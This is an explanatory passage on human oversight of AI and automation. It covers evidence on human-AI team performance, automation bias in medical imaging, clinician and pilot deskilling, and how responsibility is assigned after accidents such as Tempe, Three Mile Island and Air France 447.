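The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. If people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). If the AI outperformed people, adding the person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Two tasks from a single set of experiments illustrate this:

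| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. People who could barely tell a fake review from a real one had little basis for choosing which of the AI's answers to reject. This is awkward for human oversight because an organisation has most reason to buy an AI system when it outperforms the staff, which is when the staff seem least able to correct it.

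The type of task also mattered. In decision tasks, people choose from a fixed set of options, as they do when judging whether a scan shows a bleed. Human-AI combinations showed a performance loss on these tasks (g = −0.27) and a possible gain on tasks that involved creating content (g = 0.19, not statistically significant).

The meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction when it used only studies from 2022 and 2023 (*Confirmation bias*, 2025), which gave grounds for hoping that the loss was temporary, but the loss appears again in newer work. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI, which produces text and images (*AutoAnalysis*, 2026). They used AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers, and arrived at 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever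 was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

Only 54 of the newer experiments tested the AI alone, so the second figure is based on far fewer experiments than the first. Without outliers, it shrinks to −0.20, close to the 2024 result. Many of the experiments presumably tested models weaker than today's, since papers take time to publish. If people lose most when the AI is better than they are, stronger models won't necessarily close the gap.

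People can also do worse than an AI by ignoring its good advice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases with or without access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Doctors with access scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%.

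The two meta-analyses show that a hospital can't assume a competent person using a good AI tool will do better than the tool alone, but they don't show that it should remove the radiologist. Both measure average performance in experiments, most of which had nothing to do with safety, and give no special weight to the rare error that kills someone. They also reflect the AI's accuracy at the time of the experiments, whereas a hospital's tool can become less accurate over time.

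### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence for combining people and AI comes from breast screening in Sweden. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious findings for them.

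Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* in January 2026. The table combines them with an earlier analysis of the same women, using the figures in Sánchez's review.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
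| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. So they found more cancers with less work and the same specificity.

Some reports slightly overstated the trial's results. According to ecancer, AI support reduced later diagnoses by 12%. That was the observed difference, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI support was not meaningfully worse on this measure, and it did.

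Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from extra cancers found at screening. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while cancers between screenings fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers would have become dangerous later, but others might never have harmed the woman. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure deaths or this kind of overdiagnosis.

### Why the trial and the experiments point in different directions

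Taib and colleagues selected cancers that the software had missed, while the Swedish trial counted all cancers. Automation bias could also have caused harm in the trial, hidden by a larger benefit on the cancers that the AI marked.

If AI support lowers detection by 32 percentage points on the cancers the software misses, as it did for the NHS readers, the effect on overall sensitivity depends on how many it misses. The software missed 35% of the cancers in their test set, so overall sensitivity would fall by about 11 points. To offset this, readers' detection of the cancers the software marked would have to rise by 17 points. If the software missed only 5% of cancers, the loss would be 1.6 points, and a rise of 1.7 points on the marked cancers would offset it. A large bias can therefore do little total damage if the AI is rarely wrong, but readers would still be less likely to detect the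 cancers it misses.

The workflow also differed. Dratsch's radiologists each saw a finished answer and had to accept or reject it. In Sweden, the AI's risk scores also determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, and those with the highest scores still got two readers. A hospital that copied this for head CT would send high-scoring scans to a second radiologist. But the Swedish workload fell because two radiologists had previously read every mammogram. A hospital that has always used one radiologist per scan would miss most of that reduction, and its patients with low-scoring scans would be no better protected than before.

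People may also treat AI differently when it takes a colleague's place. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, either a person or the AI read each mammogram first, and then a second person read it. The odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after a wrong AI reading as after a wrong human one, so these readers were evidently willing to overrule the AI. Overall accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8%, against 85.0% with a human), because the AI had lower specificity at the threshold the researchers chose.

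The experiments also differ from ordinary work, which makes it hard to apply their percentages to it. In the main part of Dratsch's experiment, 30% of the suggestions were wrong. In the NHS test set, the software was wrong on 28 of 60 cases, and two-thirds of the women had cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in the Swedish trial. Readers who see frequent errors have reason to become suspicious of the software, and those who know that many of the women have cancer have reason to look harder. Both effects would lead readers to accept wrong advice less often in the experiments than at work. On the other hand, a radiologist at work can look up old scans, ask a colleague and take as long as the shift allows, and knows that a patient's life may depend on the answer.

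It isn't clear which of these effects is larger. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the effects are. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that the controlled experiments in imaging cover mammography, chest X-rays and pathology, and that none has yet given sonographers deliberately wrong AI suggestions during live scanning. Work in control rooms and cockpits is even less like a radiologist's work of reading one image at a time, so an air traffic authority shouldn't apply the 39% or the 80.5% to its own staff.

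A good trial of one product doesn't show whether other products work. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes older software for marking mammograms. US clinics adopted it widely, and insurers paid for it, before studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to find the expected benefit.

### Showing explanations

If people follow wrong advice because they can't see the reasoning behind it, an explanation should help. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in an experiment that the medical journal JAMA published in 2023. Clinicians diagnosed three conditions, sometimes with predictions from an ordinary AI model and sometimes with predictions from one that the researchers had made systematically biased. Some predictions came with an image-based explanation of what the model had relied on. McKnight's Senior Living gives the results:

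| What the clinicians saw | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 2.9 points higher |
| Ordinary model with explanation | 4.4 points higher |
| Biased model | 11.3 points lower |
| Biased model with explanation | 9.1 points lower |

The explanations recovered about two of the eleven points lost with the biased model, a difference that was not statistically significant. According to Healthcare Dive, nearly 67% of the participants didn't know that a model could be systematically biased, and the researchers thought written explanations might work better than images. Pesapane objects on more basic grounds to coloured maps that highlight part of a scan, because they show where the model found something but not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

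The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. *AutoAnalysis* found larger gains over people working alone when the AI explained its answers, but Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory because the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. The finding also concerns average performance, which explanations could raise by persuading people to accept more of the AI's correct answers, without helping them reject the wrong ones.

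### Showing uncertainty, or withholding the output

The CT tool shows a probability beside each region it highlights, which should help the radiologist judge when to doubt it. There is little evidence that such displays work, and the 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect from showing the AI's confidence. Pesapane warns that the number can also mislead, since a score of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of disease unless someone has calibrated it. General warnings also seem to do little. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment with chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect advice even after researchers had told them that the system was unreliable.

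Another approach is to hide the outputs most likely to be wrong. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) use a second model to select which predictions to withhold, and report that this can improve the joint performance of people and AI. After their knee study, Wang and colleagues also proposed suppressing some of the AI's output.

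The CT tool's display would need to distinguish a withheld result from a negative one. If both appeared as a scan with no flag, the radiologist might mistake the scans the tool was least certain about for negative ones. A message that the tool has no result for this scan would avoid the confusion. The method still couldn't withhold a mistake that neither model detects.

Vendors can also change the threshold at which a tool flags a scan. Taib and colleagues suggest that vendors should focus on reducing missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false marks. But reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases with no marks to 34 seconds for cases with four or more. Suppose the vendor of the CT tool lowered the threshold so that the tool caught 98 of the 100 bleeds instead of 95, but wrongly flagged 15% of the other 1,900 scans instead of 5%. The number of flags would rise from 190 to 383, and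 about three-quarters of them would be wrong. Radiologists who see that many false alarms may start to dismiss correct flags as well.

*AutoAnalysis* somewhat supports a more radical change, in which the person and the AI do different parts of the task instead of both answering the same question. Experiments that divided the task this way had better results relative to whichever of the two did better alone. This finding too is exploratory, and the 2024 meta-analysis included only three experiments in which the researchers fixed the division in advance.

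### Asking for the person's own judgement first

Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own reading before they open the AI's output, as Sterz and colleagues suggested for overseers in general. Two experiments used this order and had different results.

Edström, Makouei and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules*, had 20 medical students and doctors scan the same five patients, each with a thyroid lump. The participants recorded their own assessment, ran an AI analysis on an image they had chosen, and then assessed the lump again. The researchers worked out whether each assessment called for a biopsy. Using the AI changed this recommendation in only 11 of 90 usable cases. Four changes were from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong, and overall accuracy was almost unchanged (69.8% before, 69.3% after).

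The split of seven to four could easily be due to chance, since a fair coin tossed 11 times gives a split at least that uneven more than half the time. The trial also had only one patient with cancer, whose lump the AI identified as malignant in 15% of attempts. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who held the probe, even though everyone scanned the same patients with the same type of software. In live ultrasound, the overseer's own choice of image therefore affects whether the AI's advice is right.

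In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) showed 20 chest X-rays to 231 emergency doctors in Türkiye. Half showed a pneumothorax, which is air that has leaked into the space around a lung. Each doctor first said whether they saw a pneumothorax, then saw the software's annotation and said whether they would order a CT scan. In the subtle cases, doctors first answered "no pneumothorax" 339 times, and in 211 of those (62%) they said they would order a CT after seeing the alert.

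Committing to an answer evidently didn't stop these doctors from accepting help. But the researchers used only X-rays that the software had read correctly, so the experiment can't show whether the doctors would have resisted a false alert. In about 30% of the responses, the second answer logically contradicted the first, and the researchers kept these responses in the analysis.

Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the AI's output from the start, so neither measures how much the order matters. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that Gommers and colleagues are testing whether to show the output as soon as a radiologist opens the mammogram or only on request.

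Recording a clinician's first judgement is useful even if it doesn't reduce bias. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, recommend logging the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting how often correct decisions became incorrect as well as how often incorrect ones were corrected. A hospital that logged only the CT tool's output and the final report couldn't tell whether the radiologist had independently agreed with the tool or deferred to it.

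In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had revised their first reading of a mammogram after seeing AI output. When they changed the BI-RADS category, some said they had overlooked something the AI flagged, and a similar number said they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A log of final diagnoses would not show these changes in confidence, but a radiologist who becomes more certain without good reason may be less likely to ask a colleague for a second look.

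A hospital that wants independent first readings also has to check what the radiologist can infer before opening the scan. If the CT tool moves flagged scans to the top of the list, a scan's position reveals the tool's result even if the screen hides the flag. A coordinator could assign urgent scans one at a time without saying why, but the radiologist would probably guess. The hospital may have to choose between reading likely bleeds sooner and getting a first opinion that the tool hasn't influenced.

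## How skills fade when AI does the work

Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice. It develops more slowly than automation bias, which affects people while the AI is running. Deskilling shows up when the AI is off or wrong and someone who has had its help for months has to do the task alone.

Before the hospital bought the CT tool, a radiologist who read about 55 head scans per shift had to find two or three bleeds unaided. Now the tool leaves the radiologist only about one to find every seven shifts, as calculated earlier. Those bleeds are probably harder to spot than average, since the tool missed them, and the radiologist gets no warning of them. A radiologist who reads every scan before looking at the tool's output still gets this practice, but saves less time.

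### Lost, learned wrongly or never learned

Deskilling, strictly speaking, happens only to people who had the skill to begin with. Someone can also learn a skill in a distorted form. Levartovsky and Kopylov (2025), in a letter about AI in colonoscopy, warn that doctors may end up looking for the AI's markings instead of for polyps. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the bowel wall when AI was on. A doctor with this habit may do well on the polyps that the software recognises and badly on the flat ones it tends to overlook. (The experiment measured eye movements with the AI running, so it doesn't show that the habit persists without it.)

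Trainees may never acquire the skills that AI takes over. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (Vaishya and Vaish, 2026) describes a trainee surgeon planning treatment for a complex fracture. Traditionally, the trainee interprets the images, examines the patient and proposes a plan, which a senior surgeon challenges. If AI immediately supplies the classification and a recommended operation, the trainee may become good at checking answers without learning to produce them. The trainee also lacks the years of cases against which an experienced surgeon can test the AI's advice.

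This argument comes from educational theory, and the little direct evidence cited here is against it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI performed better in their later colonoscopies than doctors who trained conventionally. AI can also teach, for example by pointing out a polyp that the trainee overlooked. But the study covered only six doctors, so one or two talented people could have produced the difference.

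### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling also comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced polyp-detecting software in late 2021. As part of a trial, doctors used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced (795 patients) and in the three months after (648).

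The share of these colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma or cancer fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Doctors with higher detection rates prevent more cancers, so a real fall of this size would matter to patients. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), but the totals, about 49 in the first period and 41 in the second, are too small to rule out a moderate decline.

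The study had no comparison clinics without AI, so it can't show whether detection would have fallen anyway. A change in the mix of patients could have lowered it. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but the new patients could have differed in other ways. The researchers also had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel.

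The results on AI days add to the doubt. An earlier trial found that this software raised detection by about 20% in relative terms, so detection with AI should have been around 34% (28.4% × 1.2) if neither the doctors nor the patients had changed. It was 25.3%, lower than the rate without AI a few months earlier. The doctors may also have begun to search less carefully on AI days, but a change in the patients that lowered detection both with and without AI would explain the result equally well.

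Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. If so, the doctors could still find the adenomas but weren't trying as hard, and the problem might pass quickly. In their reply to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call the work hypothesis-generating and ask for trials to test whether the effect is real.

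### Studies that found no decline

Mori also worked on a Norwegian trial that tested this more directly. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

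| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced (100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced, but the trial can't rule out a substantial loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The inexperienced doctors gained more than a year of practice between the first phase and the last, which could have hidden some deskilling.

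Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Deskilling might therefore be real but temporary. Even temporary deskilling would be a problem for a hospital whose CT tool suddenly crashed, because its radiologists would have had no time to readjust to working without it.

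A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025), is closer to that situation. It analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a centre that had AI in half its examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve, and the others showed no significant change. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 doctors, far more than either of the others, but it was not randomised. Pedersen and colleagues object that ordinary learning over three years could have masked a loss of skill.

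So far, one study has found a decline and two have not. In an October 2026 review, Sánchez found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in the Polish study. That same month, Vaishya and Vaish treated falling detection in colonoscopy as part of an established pattern across medicine, but these three studies do not establish such a pattern.

### What pilots keep and what they forget

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have. Their autopilots and flight computers mostly follow programmed rules rather than learning from data, but like AI, they leave people with less practice.

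Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots' hand-flying skills had faded little. On the arrival, with both the autopilot and the display that shows pilots how to steer switched off, they strayed from the assigned course once in 48 attempts and from the assigned altitude five times. With the autopilot on, they never strayed from the course and strayed from the altitude once. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all these systems off.

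The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with flying by hand. The researchers took away the flight computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and works out the next step, and had them navigate with radio beacons and paper charts.

| Task | Pilots out of 16 who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Navigate to a radio beacon | 1 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 |
| Identify the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 |
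| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning the landing | 6 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind. Nearly all the pilots could still operate the beacon equipment, but they made mistakes because they didn't keep checking where they were and what had to happen next. Four read an altitude off the chart, said it aloud, and then failed to descend to it.

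Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings that would have identified the fault. When the pilot's own altimeter began to lag, all 16 remarked that something was wrong, but five never checked the other altimeters in the cockpit, and 12 drifted more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading became false, 15 of the 16 slowed until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off four or more times. (Faulty airspeed readings also preceded the loss of Air France 447 in 2009, which the next section covers.)

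The pilots who made more navigation errors also reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight. Casner and colleagues take this as a sign that pilots who follow what the automation is doing keep their skills better. But this is a correlation among 16 people, and weaker navigators might daydream more. The researchers also tested each pilot only once, so they inferred the loss of skill from the fact that all 16 remembered thorough training in beacon navigation and none still practised it.

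Other research finds that hand-flying skills fade too. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an instrument landing by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. This doesn't necessarily contradict Casner and colleagues, because they counted only errors beyond a set limit, such as 300 feet, and a pilot can become noticeably less precise without exceeding it.

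*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a study for the FAA, compared pilots who were current with pilots who had not flown for 6 to 12 or 12 to 24 months. Knowledge of how the flight computer and autopilot work and interact seemed to fade faster than knowledge of basic flight controls. Collecting and combining information also seemed more fragile than planning. These findings are tentative because each group had only eight pilots. But half of all the pilots had trouble programming and verifying a holding pattern (a loop that aircraft fly while they wait), and this was unrelated to how long they had been away.

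### Fewer inspections at refineries

Process plants use AI to predict which equipment is likely to fail. Speakers on a 2026 conference panel said such tools had led to fewer manual inspections at some refineries, according to Zawya, a business news site. They worried about over-reliance and new blind spots.

This evidence is weak because the report has only one sentence on the refineries, with no plant or tool named and no indication of how far inspections fell. Fewer inspections may also have been the goal, since a good prediction tool lets staff skip equipment that is in no danger of failing.

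Even a large drop in inspections wouldn't necessarily mean that inspectors were losing their skill. Suppose a refinery used to inspect 1,000 sections of pipe a year and found 20 that were dangerously thin. An AI tool now selects 300 sections, including 18 of the 20. The inspectors do 70% fewer inspections but see almost as many thin sections as before, so they get nearly the same practice at recognising one. The danger is the two thin sections among the 700 that nobody inspects. To find out whether such sections exist, the refinery would have to keep inspecting a random sample of the sections the tool doesn't select.

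If the refinery instead relied on the tool to interpret the measurements, its inspectors would lose practice at judging a pipe's condition, and a count of inspections wouldn't reveal this.

### Certified but out of practice

Many safety cases rely on a person to take over when the AI fails. A hospital's plan for an outage of the CT tool might name the radiologist on duty, who has a valid licence and a certificate from the vendor's course. The licence and certificate show that the radiologist could once do the work, perhaps before the tool arrived.

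Pilots can overestimate how well they fly without automation. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary, the pilots believed they had retained a high degree of skill, but they flew all five manoeuvres below the standard for a US airline transport pilot certificate. An organisation can't count on people to report a decline in their skills that they haven't noticed.

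The organisation may also be unaware that skills have faded. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of just over 20 airlines, 30% of which admitted to limited knowledge of how well their pilots fly by hand. Some respondents said that many airlines discourage or forbid practising hand flying on normal flights, and that pilots avoid it because they fear the airline's data monitoring will pick up their mistakes.

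Under the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, a fallback operator who can no longer do the task lacks causal power, just like one whose stop button is broken. Vaishya and Vaish maintain that the surgeon remains responsible when AI recommends the wrong operation. Taken together with their warning about trainees, this means that a surgeon could have to answer for a judgement that their training never taught them to make. The people who designed that training, or who arranged the work so that practice stopped, should have to answer for it as well. In the hospital, that would include the head of radiology, who owns the tool and can find out when each radiologist last read a set of scans without it. (How to organise such practice comes in the section on training.)

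### Which skills can lapse

Some lost skills are not worth saving. In another letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe "skill reallocation". A doctor who no longer has to search every frame for polyps may spend more effort on exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if the organisation fails to preserve the abilities that people need when automation is "absent, degraded, or misleading".

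The Polish study measured a fall in one task and no improvement in any other, so they go too far in claiming that it shows reallocation already happening. But their condition is a good test. An organisation can apply it to one skill at a time by asking what would happen if nobody had the skill any more and the AI stopped, got worse or gave a wrong answer.

Suppose the CT tool also calculated the volume of each bleed. Radiologists could safely forget how to trace a bleed's outline precisely, because a rough estimate of the volume would be enough if the tool stopped working. They would still need to be able to make that estimate, which would also let them notice a volume that was wrong by a factor of ten. Similarly, people who use calculators can forget long division but need some sense of how big the answer should be.

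Finding a bleed on an unflagged scan fails the test, because the missing flag misleads the radiologist and there is no other safeguard. The hospital could let that skill lapse only if something else reliably caught the bleeds the tool missed. Keeping track of the aircraft's position also fails the test, since a pilot who doesn't know where the aircraft should be can't tell that the computer is taking it to the wrong place.

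The amount of warning also matters. If a vendor gives a year's notice before withdrawing a product, staff have time to relearn what it did for them, but a pilot whose airspeed readings fail has to manage with whatever skill is left. Relearning is an option only for people who once had the skill or can still find someone to teach them. A hospital might therefore reasonably let its senior radiologists stop practising a skill that it still requires every trainee to learn.

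## How blame is shared out after an accident, and when it is fair

Suppose the CT tool misses a bleed, a radiologist who has got out of the habit of searching unflagged scans misses it too, and the patient dies. The radiologist made the last mistake, but the head of radiology let the skill lapse and the vendor built the tool. A court can divide the compensation among the three without deciding whether any of them deserves blame. Whether someone deserves blame usually depends on two conditions.

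The first condition is control, meaning that the person could have prevented the harm. The second is knowledge, meaning that they knew, or should have known, that it was likely. Sterz and colleagues' "causal power" and "epistemic access", described earlier, are versions of these conditions. A radiologist is not to blame for missing a bleed if they studied the scan and it was too blurred to show it, but they are to blame if they signed off the scan without opening it, because they chose not to look.

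People can meet these conditions at some moments but not others. A driver who falls asleep has no control in the second before the crash, but had plenty an hour earlier, when they felt tired and kept driving. Much of the disagreement over blame for AI accidents is about how far back to look.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can cause harms for which nobody is responsible. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) gives a short version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

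1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour.
2. Nobody can fully predict a machine that learns, because it follows patterns in data, not rules that somebody wrote.
3. So when it does harm in a way that nobody could predict, neither its maker nor its operator is responsible.
4. The machine can't be responsible either.
5. So nobody is.

This gap covers fewer accidents than it seems to. The CT vendor can't predict which scans the tool will get wrong, but it knows that the tool misses about 5 bleeds in every 100. That is enough for the vendor to decide whether to sell the tool and what warnings to give. The gap exists only for kinds of failure that nobody had reason to expect or test for. For example, a routine update to a scanner might make the tool miss bleeds in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed.

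In 2021 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci split the problem into four gaps, which *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) summarises. The last column applies them to the CT tool.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | The vendor, the hospital and the radiologist all acted reasonably, and the patient still died |
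| Moral accountability | A person who can explain their own decision | The radiologist changed a diagnosis because of the tool's score and can't say what lay behind the score |
| Public accountability | An explanation that an institution can give the public | The hospital can't tell an inquest why the tool left the scan unflagged |
| Active responsibility | Anyone in a position to prevent the harm | Nobody has the job of watching the tool's error rate |

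Closing one gap can leave the others open. If the hospital assigns the safety officer to watch the error rate, it closes the gap in active responsibility, but the officer may still be unable to explain a particular miss.

Also in 2021, Daniel Tigard replied to Matthias that there is no such gap. In his view, holding someone responsible can mean several things, including asking them to justify a decision, judging what it reveals about them and imposing a penalty. If one of these makes no sense after an accident, another usually will, and people can adapt these practices to new technology as they have before.

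Tigard is right that a hospital can always arrange for somebody to answer. The head of radiology can explain what happened, apologise and change the protocol without having done anything wrong. But Matthias was concerned with who deserves blame, and agreeing to answer for a death doesn't make someone guilty of it. Both positions can hold if some accidents leave people who must answer for them but nobody who is to blame. The practical danger is that an organisation or the public will blame someone anyway.

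### Tracking and tracing

"Meaningful human control" is an attempt to stop these gaps from forming. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* describes it as a property of the whole arrangement of people and machines, with two conditions:

- Tracking: the system's behaviour responds to the relevant facts and to human reasons.
- Tracing: a responsible person or institution understands the system. In the original theory, by Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, this person must also recognise that others can rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

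Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* gives the example of a drone swarm whose users control its purpose, operating boundaries and any morally significant classifications, but not every movement.

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 failed the tracking condition. Drivers have an obvious reason not to hit a person who crosses the road in the wrong place. But Uber's software made no allowance for pedestrians outside crosswalks, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Each time the software reclassified the woman as a different kind of object, it also discarded the history of her movements, so it couldn't predict her path.

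Uber also did poorly on tracing, which requires that at least one person both understand the system and be answerable for it. The NTSB found that Uber's self-driving division lacked staff with a background in safety management. Its engineers knew a lot about the software, while the operator in the driver's seat knew that she would have to answer for a crash.

A company that took both conditions seriously would have to write down which facts and reasons its system must respond to, test whether it does, and limit its use where it fails. It would also have to name someone who understands those limits, can enforce them and accepts responsibility for the results. For the CT tool, this could be the head of radiology, provided the vendor has told them how badly the tool performs on children.

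The theory is less clear on whose reasons the system should track. If the hospital's executives want faster reports and its patients want every bleed found, a tool with a high threshold tracks the executives' reasons but not the patients'. The conditions therefore help only after someone has decided what the system should protect.

### The moral crumple zone

The crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) draws on two accidents to describe how a human operator can similarly absorb the blame when a complex system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation but harms the operator.

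In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut down automatically, as it should have. A relief valve then opened to release pressure and jammed, so cooling water drained out. A backup supply also failed because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this.

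The operators had no direct reading of the water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the remaining backup pumps. For more than 16 hours the reactor did not get enough cooling, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

Two weeks later the Los Angeles Times ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission identified systemic problems, but wrote that without human failures the accident would have been "a minor incident". The operators had control, since they could have left the pumps running, but they lacked knowledge, and the fault for that lay mostly with the people who designed the control room. The managers had known about the clogged pipe for weeks and had kept the reactor running.

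Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight computer turned off the protection that normally stops a pilot from stalling the aircraft. One pilot pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled. At one point, one pilot was pushing forward while another pulled back, and neither knew because they couldn't feel each other's inputs through the controls. The nose rose so far that the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the water 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

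French investigators listed several causes, including training and how the aircraft's systems gave feedback. American news reports focused on the pilots and mentioned only later that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish also points to a US rule that makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of an aircraft. The rule has stayed the same for decades, even though software has taken over most of the flying.

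Air France 447 is a less clear example than Three Mile Island. The aircraft was still above 30,000 feet more than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, and the crew could have saved it by lowering the nose and keeping it down, as every pilot learns to do. But two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, where pilots mainly monitor the automation. False airspeed readings also led nearly all the pilots in Casner and colleagues' simulator experiment to set off the stall warning. If nearly everyone in a profession makes the same first mistake, it is weak evidence against any individual. The crew's failure to recover over the next four minutes is harder to excuse, though the misleading warning partly explains it.

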